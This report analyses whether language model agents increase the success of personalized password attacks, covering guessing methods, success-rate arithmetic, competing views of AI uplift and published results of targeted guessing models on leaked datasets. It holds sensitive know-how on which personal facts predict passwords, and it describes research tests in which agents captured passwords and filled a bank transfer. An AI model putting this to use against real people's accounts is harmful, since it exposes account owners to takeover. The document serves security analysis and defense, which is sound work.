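# How much language model agents raise the success of personalized credential attacks

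## How passwords are guessed, reused and stolen, and what counts as success

*Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites research that puts the average user at 80 to 107 online accounts, too many for anyone to memorize a random password for each. So people use words, names, dates and small changes to passwords they already have, which makes their passwords easier to guess. In a personalized credential attack, the attacker starts from facts about the target, or from one of the target's leaked passwords, and tries passwords that person would plausibly have chosen for another account.

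Morris and Thompson published the first report on password guessing in 1979, when dictionary words were enough to crack a third of 3,289 passwords, according to *A Survey on Password Guessing* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). Later researchers used statistical models trained on leaked passwords, and then neural networks. The newest possible method is to use an agent, a language model that plans steps and uses tools such as web search or a command line. Whether agents make attacks on particular people succeed more often depends on the type of attack and how success is counted, and published figures differ widely on both.

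### Ways into an account

In trawling guessing, the attacker tries common passwords without regard to whose account it is. This works because many people pick the same ones. Real-world data in *Passwords* (2020) suggest that trying the most popular password once on each account opens nearly 1% of accounts on a site. In password spraying, the form trawling takes at live login pages, the attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service* (2017) also lists trawling among the online attacks. Tran and colleagues limit trawling to stolen databases, reasoning that a login page requires a username before it accepts a guess. This is too narrow, because an attacker with a list of usernames can try the same popular password on each.

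Targeted guessing uses information about one person to guess that person's passwords. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted online password guessing*, divide this information into two kinds. The first is personal data (often abbreviated PII, for personally identifiable information), such as a name, birthday, username, email address or phone number. The second is a sister password, which is another of the person's passwords, known from a leak. In an example from Li and Wang, someone whose leaked password is "Shark0301" may well use "shark03" elsewhere.

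In credential stuffing, the attacker tries a leaked password unchanged. OWASP, a web security organization, describes it in *Credential stuffing* as the automated entry of stolen username and password pairs into other sites' login forms. The attack requires no guessing because it relies on people reusing passwords. It was already an industry before language models were useful to criminals. Wang and Reiter (2019), in *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts*, cite an estimate by the network company Akamai of 30 billion stuffing attempts in 2018, though they warn that companies selling defenses may exaggerate the problem. Even if the true number was a fraction of that, the baseline for measuring what agents add already includes cheap automation.

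Attackers can also steal passwords directly. In phishing, they trick people into typing a password into a fake site. Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions from a device, and a copied session can let the attacker in without a password. Long, complicated passwords don't protect against phishing or keystroke logging, according to *Strength of Passwords* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the login guidelines for federal agencies. Attackers can use a password phished from one account in stuffing and targeted guessing attacks on others.

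How common each route looks depends on whether one counts attacks or breaches. In its yearly *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) classed more than 97% of the identity attacks it saw between April and June 2025 as password spraying or brute force (repeated guessing), and 2.4% as token theft by malware. Most of these attacks presumably failed. Among actual breaches, 13% began with the abuse of credentials and 31% with a software flaw, according to Underhill (2026) in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary of the telecom company Verizon's annual study. Descope (2026), a login vendor, adds that phishing accounted for another 16%, and that the credential figure would also have been 16% had Verizon kept the previous year's categories.

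### Online and offline guessing

Every guess at a live login page goes to the site's own server, which can count failures, slow its replies or lock the account. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limit consecutive failed attempts on an account to 100 and permit stricter limits. Not every site complies. *Pass2Edit*, a paper on guessing altered passwords, cites a finding that 65% of top sites use rate limits, lockouts or similar mechanisms. Still, research on targeted attacks customarily assumes a budget of 100 guesses.

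Offline guessing begins with a stolen database. A well-run site stores hashes instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At each login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who has the database can make the same comparison for any number of guesses, with no server counting them. To slow the thief down, sites can mix a random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing. Two people with the same password then have different hashes, so the thief has to work on each account separately. Sites can also use a deliberately slow hash function, which makes each guess take longer. Even so, NIST notes that attackers can compute many billions of hashes per second.

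*Pushing on String*, an article by the security researchers Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, estimates that one would expect roughly a million guesses per account (10<sup>6</sup>) at most from an online attack, and roughly a hundred trillion (10<sup>14</sup>) at least from a credible offline one. An earlier estimate behind the offline figure assumed 1,000 graphics processors, each making a billion guesses a second for four months against a million accounts. That works out to about 10<sup>13</sup> guesses per account, so the threshold is coarse, as the article acknowledges. The gap between online and offline attacks is so wide that its exact size hardly matters. A password that survives a million guesses but not a hundred trillion would withstand the online attack but not the offline one, and making it somewhat stronger would change neither outcome.

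Few sets of passwords withstand a very large number of guesses. The article cites a study of passwords at Carnegie Mellon University, which required at least eight characters, including lowercase letters, uppercase letters, digits and symbols. Within 10<sup>14</sup> guesses, 48% of the passwords were cracked.

The same people can therefore look fairly safe or badly exposed depending on how many guesses an attacker gets. Tran and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which researchers tried to work out new passwords from old ones for the accounts of 10,374 people at a university. Five online guesses were enough to break into about 17% of the accounts. Offline, about 41% of the new passwords could be guessed in under three seconds.

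Experts disagree about how much offline attacks matter in practice. Tran and colleagues no longer regard them as a real threat, because the attacker must first obtain the hashes. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot argue in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* that offline attacks arise in fewer circumstances than people generally believe, and in only a minority of the breaches reported at the time. NIST still plans for them, which seems right for personalized attacks, because offline guessing is one way sister passwords come into circulation. For example, researchers now use a collection of more than 60 million LinkedIn passwords, with email addresses. These passwords leaked as hashes and were recovered by offline guessing. The attack on a named person's other accounts then takes place online, with few guesses.

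### What a success rate measures

The guess budget is the number of guesses an attacker gets for one account, and the success rate is the share of accounts whose password the attacker finds within it. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) gives the definition for trawling in a form that is easy to compute. Rank all passwords from most to least common, and let f<sub>i</sub> be the number of accounts in the sample that use the password at rank i. For N accounts and a budget of G guesses, the success rate is

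λ(G) = (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>G</sub>) / N.

However many guesses an attacker gets per account, the best strategy is to try the most probable passwords first. If 10 accounts in 1,000 use the most common password and 5 use the next most common, trying both on every account breaks into 1.5% of them.

Targeted guessing replaces the single public ranking of passwords with a separate ranking for each person. With 100 guesses, an attack succeeds only if the right password is among the first 100 on that person's list. *MoPE* (2025), a paper on guessing models, gives 10<sup>12</sup> guesses as typical of offline attacks. With that many guesses, the order matters less and the number of different candidates matters more. A method that works well offline may therefore add little at a login page, and a success rate means very little without the number of guesses allowed.

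Success rates also depend on which users are counted. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 73% against ordinary users within 100 guesses, and above 32% against security-savvy ones. Ten years later Li and Wang report 25.40% and 10.26%, also within 100 guesses, and call theirs the better method. The figures do not conflict, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues gave their models both a sister password and personal data. Li and Wang used the sister password alone and left out everyone who had reused it unchanged, which by the estimates they cite is 20% to 59% of users. Suppose that 40% of a population reuse the password exactly and the method finds 25% of the rest. An attacker who tries the leaked password first would then get into 55% of the accounts, but only 15% through the guessing model.

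Papers on password guessing tend to report gains as a percentage of the previous best method's success rate, and these are easy to mistake for percentage points. If the previous best method succeeds 20% of the time, a 30% relative gain raises that to 26%, an absolute gain of six percentage points. Zou, An and Wang report in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* that their model, using personal data, guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of common users within 100 guesses and beat its best rival by 15.10% to 45.98%. The second range has to be relative, since a method that succeeds at most 31.63% of the time cannot lead by 45.98 points. The absolute gain is between roughly two and ten points, however the figures in the two ranges pair up.

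### From a guessed password to a taken-over account

All these rates come from experiments on leaked data, in which a matching string counts as a success. An attacker wants accounts. Simple accounting connects the two:

expected takeovers = N × a × g × d.

An attacker who targets N people can expect to get into N × a × g × d accounts. Here, a is the share of those people for whom the attacker has usable data, which can be personal facts or a sister password (one from another of the person's accounts). The chance of finding the right password within the guess budget, given such data, is g, and the chance that the right password is enough to get in is d. For example, if an attacker targets 10,000 people and has usable data on half of them, with a guessing success of 20% and a 30% chance that the password suffices, the expected number is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 300 accounts. The published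 success rates above are estimates of g alone, because the experiments include only people for whom the data exist, which sets a to 1, and do not measure d.

The formula also covers credential stuffing, where the budget is one guess and g is the chance that the leaked password opens the other account. Phishing and infostealers steal passwords without guessing, so g does not apply to them. A rise in successful phishing, with or without AI, is therefore not evidence that guessing has improved.

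Agents might raise any of the four terms. They could raise N by reducing the labor each target requires. Microsoft (2026) says that AI lets attackers operate with greater speed and scale. Agents could raise a by searching public sources (open-source intelligence, or OSINT) for a birthday or an old username that a hurried human would miss. They could raise g by ranking candidate passwords better. The case for d is weaker, because what happens after the attacker enters the correct password depends mostly on the site, though an agent might help persuade a victim to reveal a login code.

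Defenses mainly lower g and d. Guess limits lower g by shrinking the attacker's guess budget, and blocklists of common or leaked passwords lower it by removing the candidates an attacker would try first. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides the password, lowers d. Passkeys are login keys held on a device and bound to the genuine site. Where they fully replace the password, there is no password to guess.

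Large sites also lower d by checking more than the password, which users seldom notice. *Passwords and the Evolution of Imperfect Authentication* (Bonneau, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2016) describes login as a classification problem in which the password is only one signal among many. Wang and Reiter cite a test of a detector that used features such as the time and network address of a login. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine logins, it caught 99% of attackers who logged in from the owner's usual country and 74% of the most advanced attackers in the test. If a site rejected every flagged login, d would be 0.01 for the first group and 0.26 for the second. Few sites could reject a tenth of genuine logins, so a flag more often leads to an extra check.

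Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. A fair comparison gives the attacker without AI the ordinary tools, including older guessing programs and stuffing software, and keeps the budget and targets the same. In the example above, an agent that improved g by 30%, from 0.2 to 0.26, would raise the expected takeovers from 300 to 390. An agent that left g unchanged but let the same attacker reach 100,000 people would raise them to 3,000, if the added people were as easy to research and as careless as the first 10,000. They may not be, since a sensible attacker starts with the most exposed people. Still, N can grow without the limit of 1 that applies to a, g and d.

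## Three views of what agents change

Researchers and security teams disagree about which terms agents raise in N × a × g × d. Some expect agents to make it easy to tailor attacks to individuals, so that more people face such attacks and each attack is more likely to work. Others expect more and faster attacks, but no higher chance of success against any one well-protected account. A third group expects little change, because leaked and stolen passwords already open most of the accounts that a better guess would open. Much of this debate is about cybercrime in general, so applying it to password guessing takes some interpretation.

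### Cheap personal attention

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, make the fullest case that agents will bring personalized attacks to everyone. Their paper, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), starts from the choice attackers have long faced between going deep, with great effort spent on one valuable target such as a bank, and going broad, with one generic attack that reaches millions of people. Credential stuffing is broad, because the attacker doesn't care whose accounts they get into. Going after one particular account is deep, for example by hijacking the phone number that receives its reset codes. Deep attacks take so much human labor that ordinary people have rarely had to worry about them.

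The paper explains this with what it calls a toy model:

value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit.

Attackers usually spend a lot up front, for example on leaked credentials, and need many victims to recover the money. Tailoring the attack to each victim would bring in more per person, but the labor would cost more than it earned. So attackers use whatever works on most people. Ransomware attackers, for instance, encrypt every victim's files and demand payment, even though a particular victim might pay far more to keep one email private.

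Carlini and colleagues argue that language models loosen this constraint, because a model can read unfamiliar material and adapt to it with no human involved. The model doesn't have to be reliable. If it reports weaknesses that don't exist in 10% of attempts, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. They have in mind a competent criminal group that is short of money and staff time. They expect much less benefit for states, which can already afford experts.

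For passwords, the same reasoning gives a threshold. Attacking a person individually pays when

g × d × v > c,

where v is what the account is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of researching and attacking that person. Suppose a personalized attack has a 10% chance of getting into an account worth $20, for an expected return of $2. An attacker who spends an hour on research loses money. An agent that does the same work for 50 cents makes $1.50. The guesses are no better than before, yet every $20 account is now worth individual attention. Its owner is also in more danger, having previously faced only generic attempts. In this form the argument doesn't require language models to guess better than existing software.

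This view assumes that human labor was the obstacle to personalized attacks. The targeted guessing models that Wang and colleagues published in 2016 already personalize guesses automatically once the personal data are in a file, so agents would mainly save the work of collecting the data.

The paper briefly discusses an attacker who has information about a person, and perhaps a hashed password from a breach, and who wants the password or the answer to a security question. Language models "can likely aid" this attacker in two ways. A model could gather the information by itself, for instance from social media. A model trained on leaked passwords could learn which ones are most probable for a person with those characteristics.

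Both are forecasts, from a list of attacks that the researchers considered feasible but could not find a realistic and ethical way to demonstrate. They cite one earlier paper on whether models improve targeted guessing, and describe its results as initial and qualitative. Their account of existing methods also makes the likely gain look larger than it is. It covers programs that guess the whole population's favorite passwords and tools that turn personal facts into word lists, but leaves out statistical models like those of Wang and colleagues. An attack on a hashed password also takes place offline, where the limit of 100 guesses doesn't apply. The forecast may be more convincing for security questions, because the answer is often a plain fact, such as a mother's maiden name, that an agent could find instead of guessing.

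Carlini and colleagues measured how well models find and steal sensitive information. They searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its finds were correct. The model cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the older tool. The emails are more than 20 years old, from a time when people emailed passwords more often, so Carlini and colleagues put more weight on the comparison than on the counts. In another test, models went through 540 photos taken by one of the researchers and recovered relatives' dates of birth and addresses, the kind of facts targeted guessing uses. In a third test, an agent with control of five test web servers altered the login code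 on all five to capture passwords as users typed them.

In each of these tests, the attacker already had access to the mailbox, the photos or the server. Any passwords the attacker obtained were exact, so the tests provide evidence about theft but little about guessing.

The authors thought their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable in May 2025, but they expected that to change. They cited an estimate that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. They predicted that more people will need precautions that once made sense mainly for high officials, the wealthy and political dissidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further and calls everything connected to the internet a potential target.

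### More attempts, the same odds

Organizations that respond to attacks tend to describe the change as an increase in volume. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), one attacker's advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicts gains in speed, scale and efficiency in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses under attack are "new or novel".

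For passwords, the best argument for this view is that login pages limit guesses. A page that allows 100 guesses allows the same number to a person, a script or an agent. The agent can choose better guesses only if something about the owner predicts the password. If a password manager picked the password at random from 10<sup>14</sup> possibilities, 100 guesses succeed with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>, however much the attacker knows about the owner. A second factor protects the account even if the attacker guesses the password.

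Cheap attempts may also make attackers less persistent. If trying another target costs a few cents, an attacker has little reason to keep working on a difficult one. AWS reports that the attacker it described moved on to easier targets after meeting stronger defenses. This is consistent with the toy model of Carlini and colleagues, in which an attacker can earn more by adding victims without earning more from each.

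This view depends heavily on what counts as well-kept. Many accounts have no second factor and a password that is unique but built from a pet's name and a year. Personalizing an attack could make it more likely to succeed against those accounts, even if it doesn't help against a random password. The view also describes agents as they have performed so far, and they are improving. One week after the statement that Martin quotes, the same agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A more capable agent would be no better at guessing a random password, but it might find a way around the login page.

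Only success rates on comparable accounts can show whether attackers have better odds or are just making more attempts. The number of incidents can rise even when the odds fall. For example, if attackers used to try 10,000 accounts and get into 2% of them, and now try a million and get into 1%, takeovers have risen from 200 to 10,000 while the success rate has halved.

### Leaked passwords already do the work

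The view that better guessing matters little is older than language models. *Your Pa$$word doesn't matter* (Weinert, 2019), written at Microsoft, lists seven kinds of attack on passwords. In five of them (credential stuffing, phishing, keystroke logging, finding the password written down, and extortion), the attacker gets the exact password, so its strength doesn't matter. Strength matters only in the other two, spraying and offline guessing. Most of the sprayers that Microsoft detected tried about 10 passwords, largely from the same lists of common ones. Weinert argues that attackers get creative only "when there's no easier way" and the target is worth the effort.

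Weinert makes a similar point about offline guessing, where clever guessing can help most. Weinert estimates that trying some 500 million passwords from past leaks would break more than 70% of the passwords in a stolen database, and that more inventive methods would bring the total to about 85%. The post gives no data for these figures. A better guesser might break more of the passwords that the leaked list misses than the methods of 2019 could, but it could add to the total only from those passwords.

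The same holds online. In the earlier example, 40% of people reused a leaked password unchanged and guessing added another 15%, for a total of 55%. A program that guesses 30% better would raise the 15% to 19.5% and the total to 59.5%, which is only about 8% more passwords. Where sites require a second factor, many of those extra passwords would not be enough to log in.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, add an economic reason. They studied 97,895 discussion threads about AI on underground forums, from November 2022 to December 2025, and later extended the data to July 2026. They argue that most cybercrime already runs on scripts and templates that people buy or copy, so a beginner gains little by asking a chatbot to write one. Much of what limits a criminal business is dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods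 into money, and guessing credentials more accurately does not reduce that work.

Hughes and colleagues also think laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. They give the example of Rowhammer, an intricate attack on computer memory that researchers have studied closely but criminals hardly use. A guessing model could likewise outperform every other method in a paper and still never replace credential-stuffing software, which is cheap and familiar.

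The study's evidence is limited because the forums attract mostly low-level criminals, and it leaves out organized crime groups and states. People who have found a profitable technique also have reason to keep quiet about it. The study accepts this, but argues that real gains would show up in advertisements, since sellers on the forums would want to boast of them. Overall, it finds that AI has intensified existing kinds of cybercrime without transforming them, which fits the volume view about as well as this one.

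The argument is weakest for people whose passwords have never leaked, or who have since changed all the leaked ones. Stuffing doesn't work on them, so an attacker must guess from personal data alone. If there are many such people and personal data predict their passwords well, better guessing could matter more than Weinert's list suggests.

### Where the views part

Four questions divide the three views, and evidence could settle each of them.

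**Do language models guess better?** A fair test would compare a language model with the best older program at about 100 guesses. A large gain for the model would support the claim that personal attacks are becoming likelier to work. If the gain extended to passwords chosen with some care, it would also count against the volume view. If there were no gain, agents could still bring personal attacks to more people, but only with the guesses that older software already makes. A modest gain would be compatible with the view that leaked passwords account for most of the attacks' success, but that view would be hard to maintain if a model found many passwords after the attacker had already tried every leaked one unchanged.

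**Can agents collect the data that matters?** The agent must find correct facts about ordinary people at low cost, and those people must have used the facts in their passwords. A test on volunteers with extensive public profiles would reveal little about everyone else. Accurate results for randomly chosen people, at a few cents each, would be strong evidence that personal attention has become cheap. Frequent confusion between people with the same name, or accurate facts that don't help guess passwords, would be evidence against it. The volume view could still be right if agents collect data well, provided the data don't help against well-kept accounts. Evidence that sister passwords are far more useful than anything an agent can find in public would support the view that attackers' success comes mainly from leaks, because an attacker can look up a sister password in a leaked collection without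 an agent.

**Do agents complete the attack?** If personal attention makes the difference, agents should get into accounts that stuffing and spraying have failed to open. Under the volume view, they should get into many weakly protected accounts and give up on the rest. If most of their successes began with an already stolen password, better guessing would have contributed little. Tests also have to follow an attack to its end. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, an agent inside a logged-in session at a bank's website filled in a $500 transfer, at a cost of about $3. The bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, which would have stopped a real thief.

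**Do defenses hold?** This question matters most for the volume view, which depends on well-kept accounts staying secure. That view would be weakened if agents regularly got past second factors, or past the extra checks that large sites run at login. If those defenses hold, easy personalization is still a danger to people who don't have them. Some defensive successes would weaken the view that leaks already give attackers what they need. Suppose breach monitoring removed most reused passwords, but many sites still required only a password. Stuffing would then fail more often, and a good guess at the remaining human-chosen passwords would be more useful to an attacker than it is now.

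## How well personal data alone predicts a password

An attacker who knows someone's name, birthday and username, but none of their old passwords, relies on that person having used those facts in a password. Between 2013 and 2023, researchers measured how often this works, using statistical methods that predate language models. The best method guessed 20% to 28% of passwords within 100 tries on three Chinese sites, and 7% to 11% on three English-language sites. A language model agent would make the guessing itself more dangerous only if it beat these rates. Neither range can be taken directly as the success rate of a live attack.

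### Facts from public profiles

Dürmuth, Chaabane and colleagues (2013), in *When Privacy meets Security*, started from a Markov model, which predicts each character of a password from the few before it. After "th", for example, an "e" is very likely. The probability of a whole password is the product of these predictions:

P(password) = P(c<sub>1</sub>) × P(c<sub>2</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>) × P(c<sub>3</sub> | c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>) × P(c<sub>4</sub> | c<sub>2</sub>c<sub>3</sub>) × …

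Here c<sub>i</sub> is the character in position i, and each prediction depends on at most the two characters before it. The researchers trained the model on 30 million leaked passwords and had it list guesses from most to least probable. To reorder the list for a particular target, they raised the probability of short character sequences that also occurred in the facts they had about that target.

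Personal data can also make an attack less effective. An attacker with one guess should try something personal only if it is more likely to be right than the most popular password. Giving weight to every known fact would push better generic guesses down the list. The researchers therefore estimated a separate weight for each kind of fact and gave some kinds, such as schools and employers, no extra weight.

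The test used a list of Facebook logins that someone had posted online in 2011, probably after a phishing attack. The researchers looked up the public profiles behind the email addresses and collected any visible details, including names, birthdays, locations, friends and siblings. This gave them 3,140 passwords paired with some personal data. Later studies took the personal data from leaks, so this small sample is the closest to what an attacker could gather from public pages.

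Personal data let the model guess up to 5% more passwords with budgets of up to 100 million guesses, and about 3% more with a billion. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but either is small compared with the 54% of passwords that the general model guessed with a billion tries. The gain was small because most profiles had little in common with the password. Only about 35% of the passwords shared a three-character sequence with the owner's profile, and about 10% overlapped strongly. Among the 5% with the most overlap, the model guessed more than 88%. All of these budgets are far above the 100 guesses of an online attack, so the experiment is only weak evidence about online attacks.

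### Grammars with slots for personal data

A probabilistic grammar treats a password as a template with slots. "Password123", for instance, is eight letters followed by three digits. From leaked passwords, the program learns how common each template is and how often each string fills each slot, and then multiplies:

P(password) = P(template) × P(first filling) × P(second filling) × …

Three years after the Facebook experiment, Li, Wang and Sun's *A Study of Personal Information in Human-chosen Passwords and Its Security Implications* extended the templates of a password-guessing program with slots for six kinds of personal data: name, birthday, account name, email address, phone number and government ID number. The program learns its templates from the passwords and personal data of a known set of people. For a new target, it fills the slots with that person's data and produces a ranked list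 of guesses.

Personal data helps an attacker guess passwords because a known name or birthday can be written in only a few ways. In the leak that Li and colleagues studied, the most popular password accounted for 0.3% of accounts, while 4.1% of passwords consisted of the owner's name and birthday. No single guess would match all of that 4.1%, since people write names and dates differently, but a few such guesses can succeed more often than guesses of the most popular passwords.

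The leak came from 12306, China's official railway booking site, and contained 131,389 usable passwords. Customers must give a real ID number to register, so the personal data are unusually reliable. Li and colleagues trained the program on half of the passwords and tested it on the rest. Within five guesses it found 4.8% of the test passwords, compared with 0.9% for the same kind of grammar without personal data, which needed about 2,000 more guesses to find as many. With up to 100 guesses, the personal version found roughly four to seven times as many passwords as the other. In both versions, the researchers filled the letter slots with words taken from the test passwords, an advantage no attacker would have. This inflates both success rates but distorts the comparison between them less.

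### TarGuess and RFGuess

Li and colleagues labeled each piece of personal data by its kind and length, so a five-letter name and a nine-letter name belonged to different templates. TarGuess, the 2016 framework of Wang and colleagues, labels the data by its role, such as full name, abbreviated name or birth year. It therefore treats two people who use their full names as having the same habit, even if the names differ in length.

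TarGuess contains seven models for attackers with different information. TarGuess-I, the main model for personal data alone, beat its best predecessor within 100 guesses by 46% against ordinary users and by 142% against security-savvy ones. These gains are relative, so the larger one does not necessarily mean more broken passwords. In a hypothetical example, raising the success rate from 3% to 7.3% is a 142% gain, but it adds fewer percentage points than raising it from 14% to 20.4%, a 46% gain.

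*Password Guessing Using Random Forest* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced RFGuess, which takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs as TarGuess-I. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. In RFGuess, each tree votes for the next character or piece of the target's personal data in the password, and an option's share of the votes serves as its probability. The paper also changed how ambiguous passwords are interpreted. If a person's username contains their first name, the same letters in the password could count as either, and the new method chooses the interpretation that fits the most users.

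They tested the personal-data version on six leaks, training it on half of each and guessing the passwords in the other half.

| Leak | Site | People in the sample | Found in 10 guesses | Found in 100 | Found in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12306 (2014) | Chinese, train tickets | 129,303 | 11.19% | 21.37% | 28.89% |
| CSDN (2011) | Chinese, programmers | 77,216 | 21.24% | 28.23% | 33.30% |
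| Dodonew (2011) | Chinese, e-commerce | 161,517 | 9.54% | 20.45% | 30.21% |
| ClixSense (2016) | English, paid online tasks | 2,222,045 | 5.99% | 9.51% | 13.48% |
| Rootkit (2011) | English, hacker forum | 69,418 | 6.96% | 11.40% | 14.88% |
| 000Webhost (2015) | English, web hosting | 79,580 | 3.86% | 7.31% | 10.88% |

The paper's headline claim, that RFGuess finds 20% to 28% of common users' passwords within 100 guesses, covers only the three Chinese sites. The paper also reports an improvement of 7% to 13% over earlier models, which comes mostly from its new way of labeling passwords. When Wang and colleagues gave the older models the same labels, RFGuess led the best of them by less than half a percentage point on every site at 100 guesses. The labels raised TarGuess-I from 22.9% to 27.9% on CSDN, but by only a tenth of a percentage point on each of the other two Chinese sites, and they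 made little difference on the English ones.

A neural network with the same labels scored about two to six points below RFGuess at 100 guesses. At ten million guesses, it came within about two points of RFGuess on five of the six sites. More elaborate models therefore brought little or no gain at the small numbers of guesses that matter online, and three older designs with the same information performed similarly to one another.

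All the models in this comparison used personal data, so the results don't show how many of the passwords a generic list would also have found. Popular passwords may account for much of the 21% success rate within ten guesses on CSDN. On 12306, the five most common passwords cover only about 0.9% of accounts, so personal data probably account for most of the success there.

The evidence that security-conscious people's passwords are harder to guess from personal data is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Wang and colleagues regard the users of Rootkit and 000Webhost as more security-savvy than most, because Rootkit is a hacker forum and 000Webhost mainly serves web administrators. Success rates on both were far lower than on the Chinese sites. But Rootkit's rate was higher than that of ClixSense, where people did small paid tasks, and the highest rate was on a Chinese site for programmers.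 Differences in language and in how complete the personal data was could explain as much of the gap as caution does.

### Which facts people use

In the 12306 leak, 60.1% of passwords contained at least one of six kinds of personal data. Birthdays appeared in 24.1%, account names in 23.6% and names in 22.4%. Parts of the email address appeared in 12.7%, and phone and ID numbers in about 3% each. One string can match several kinds, so these percentages overlap.

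The total depends on what counts as a match. A two-digit match with a birthday might be a coincidence, so Li and colleagues devised a measure called coverage that gives more weight to long, unbroken matches:

coverage = (l<sub>1</sub>² + l<sub>2</sub>² + … + l<sub>n</sub>²) / L²,

where L is the length of the password and each l<sub>i</sub> is the length of a stretch that matches personal data. A ten-character password with a five-letter name and three digits of a birthday scores (25 + 9)/100 = 0.34. A score of 1 means that the whole password is a single piece of personal data, which was true of 10.5% of users. The median was 0.186, slightly less than the score for a ten-character password with one five-character match. Only 9.9% scored zero, although 39.9% of the passwords had counted as free of personal data under the first, stricter test.

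A password that contains a birthday can still be hard to guess, because the attacker also has to get the rest right. In the 12306 dataset, RFGuess found about 21% of passwords within 100 guesses, while roughly three times as many contained personal data.

In the Facebook experiment, much the same kinds of personal data overlapped most with passwords. For each kind, Dürmuth and colleagues looked at the 5% of passwords that overlapped with it most. On average, 58% of the three-character sequences in those passwords also occurred in the username. The figure was 50% for birthdays, 31% for first names, 23% for education and work, and 13% for locations. The birthday result is uncertain because birthdays affected the guessing for only seven profiles and helped with two of them. The much larger 12306 sample gives better evidence that birthdays matter, at least in China.

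Usernames are especially useful to an attacker, who often needs one to attempt a login anyway. For the 5% of Facebook passwords closest to their owners' data, usernames alone found about 82%, and adding all the other facts raised that only to about 88%. Dürmuth and colleagues also tried to register accounts at 48 popular sites, and 27 accepted a password identical to the username. Their model gave no extra weight to the names of friends, schools and employers, which would take an agent some searching to find.

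Outside China, there are few figures on how often passwords contain personal data. *How many Australian Internet users' passwords contain personal info?* (2011) summarizes an Australian survey of 1,000 people, in which 22% said that theirs did. That figure may be too low, because some people may not have wanted to admit it. But the question covered all of a person's passwords, so someone with one such password among twenty could truthfully answer yes, and the share of individual passwords could be lower than 22%.

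### How far the numbers carry over

The 12306 sample probably makes personal data look more predictive than they are. Li and colleagues mention reports that attackers assembled the file by trying logins from earlier leaks, and *Personal Information Leakage of Internet Users* (He and Liu, 2023) also attributes the breach to credential stuffing. If so, everyone in the file had used the same password somewhere else. Counts in the RFGuess paper are consistent with this. Of the people in both the 12306 and Dodonew leaks, 71% had the same password on the two sites, above the 20% to 59% that Li and Wang cite for users in general. People who reuse passwords probably also prefer memorable ones, such as those containing personal data. The file is also about 93% male, and 61.0% of the men's passwords contained personal data, compared with 54.1% of the women's. With equal numbers of men and women, the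 overall share would have been about 57.6% instead of 60.1%.

Wang and colleagues had to add personal data to the CSDN, Dodonew and 000Webhost leaks by matching email addresses across leaks. The matched samples contain only 0.5% to 1.2% of the accounts in each leak, all from people who had used the same address on at least two breached sites. The samples may therefore overrepresent people who reuse passwords, which would raise the success rates. The effect could be small, though, because careful people also keep the same email address.

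The Chinese results would probably overstate the danger to English speakers. Li and colleagues found that Chinese users rely heavily on digits, and birthdays are easy to write as digits. The English range of 7% to 11% is too low for ordinary English speakers whose details an attacker knows in full, because the leaks include no phone numbers and are missing many other personal details, and two of the three sites attracted technical users. The true figure may lie between the two ranges, but no test has separated the effects of language, technical users' caution and missing data.

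The researchers also started with personal data already matched to the right person, and on 12306 that data was nearly always correct. An attacker who has to search for a birthday will sometimes find nothing, or find someone else's, so the published rates are too high for people the attacker knows only by name. For close acquaintances the rates may be too low, because the leaks don't include pets, partners or children. Tran and colleagues judged in 2022 that automated guessing models still fell far short of real attackers, which would also make the published rates too low.

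Training on half of a leak and testing on the other half also raises the rates. The program learns the habits of a site's users from tens of thousands of their passwords, which an attacker would have only if the site had already leaked. Wang and colleagues defend the method by noting that several large companies, including Yahoo and Twitter, have been breached more than once. But in their tests of trawling guessing, which doesn't target a particular user, RFGuess did slightly better than the neural network when both trained on the site they attacked, and slightly worse when both trained on a different one.

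The effect of the leaks' age is harder to judge. All six date from 2011 to 2016, and none came from a bank. Li and colleagues infer from the passwords that 12306 required only six characters at the time, and they note that it later changed its policy. Stricter rules and password managers have probably made some passwords harder to guess since then, in which case the old rates are too high. But Tran and colleagues report that people often satisfy such rules by adding personal information, so the rules may have helped less than their designers hoped.

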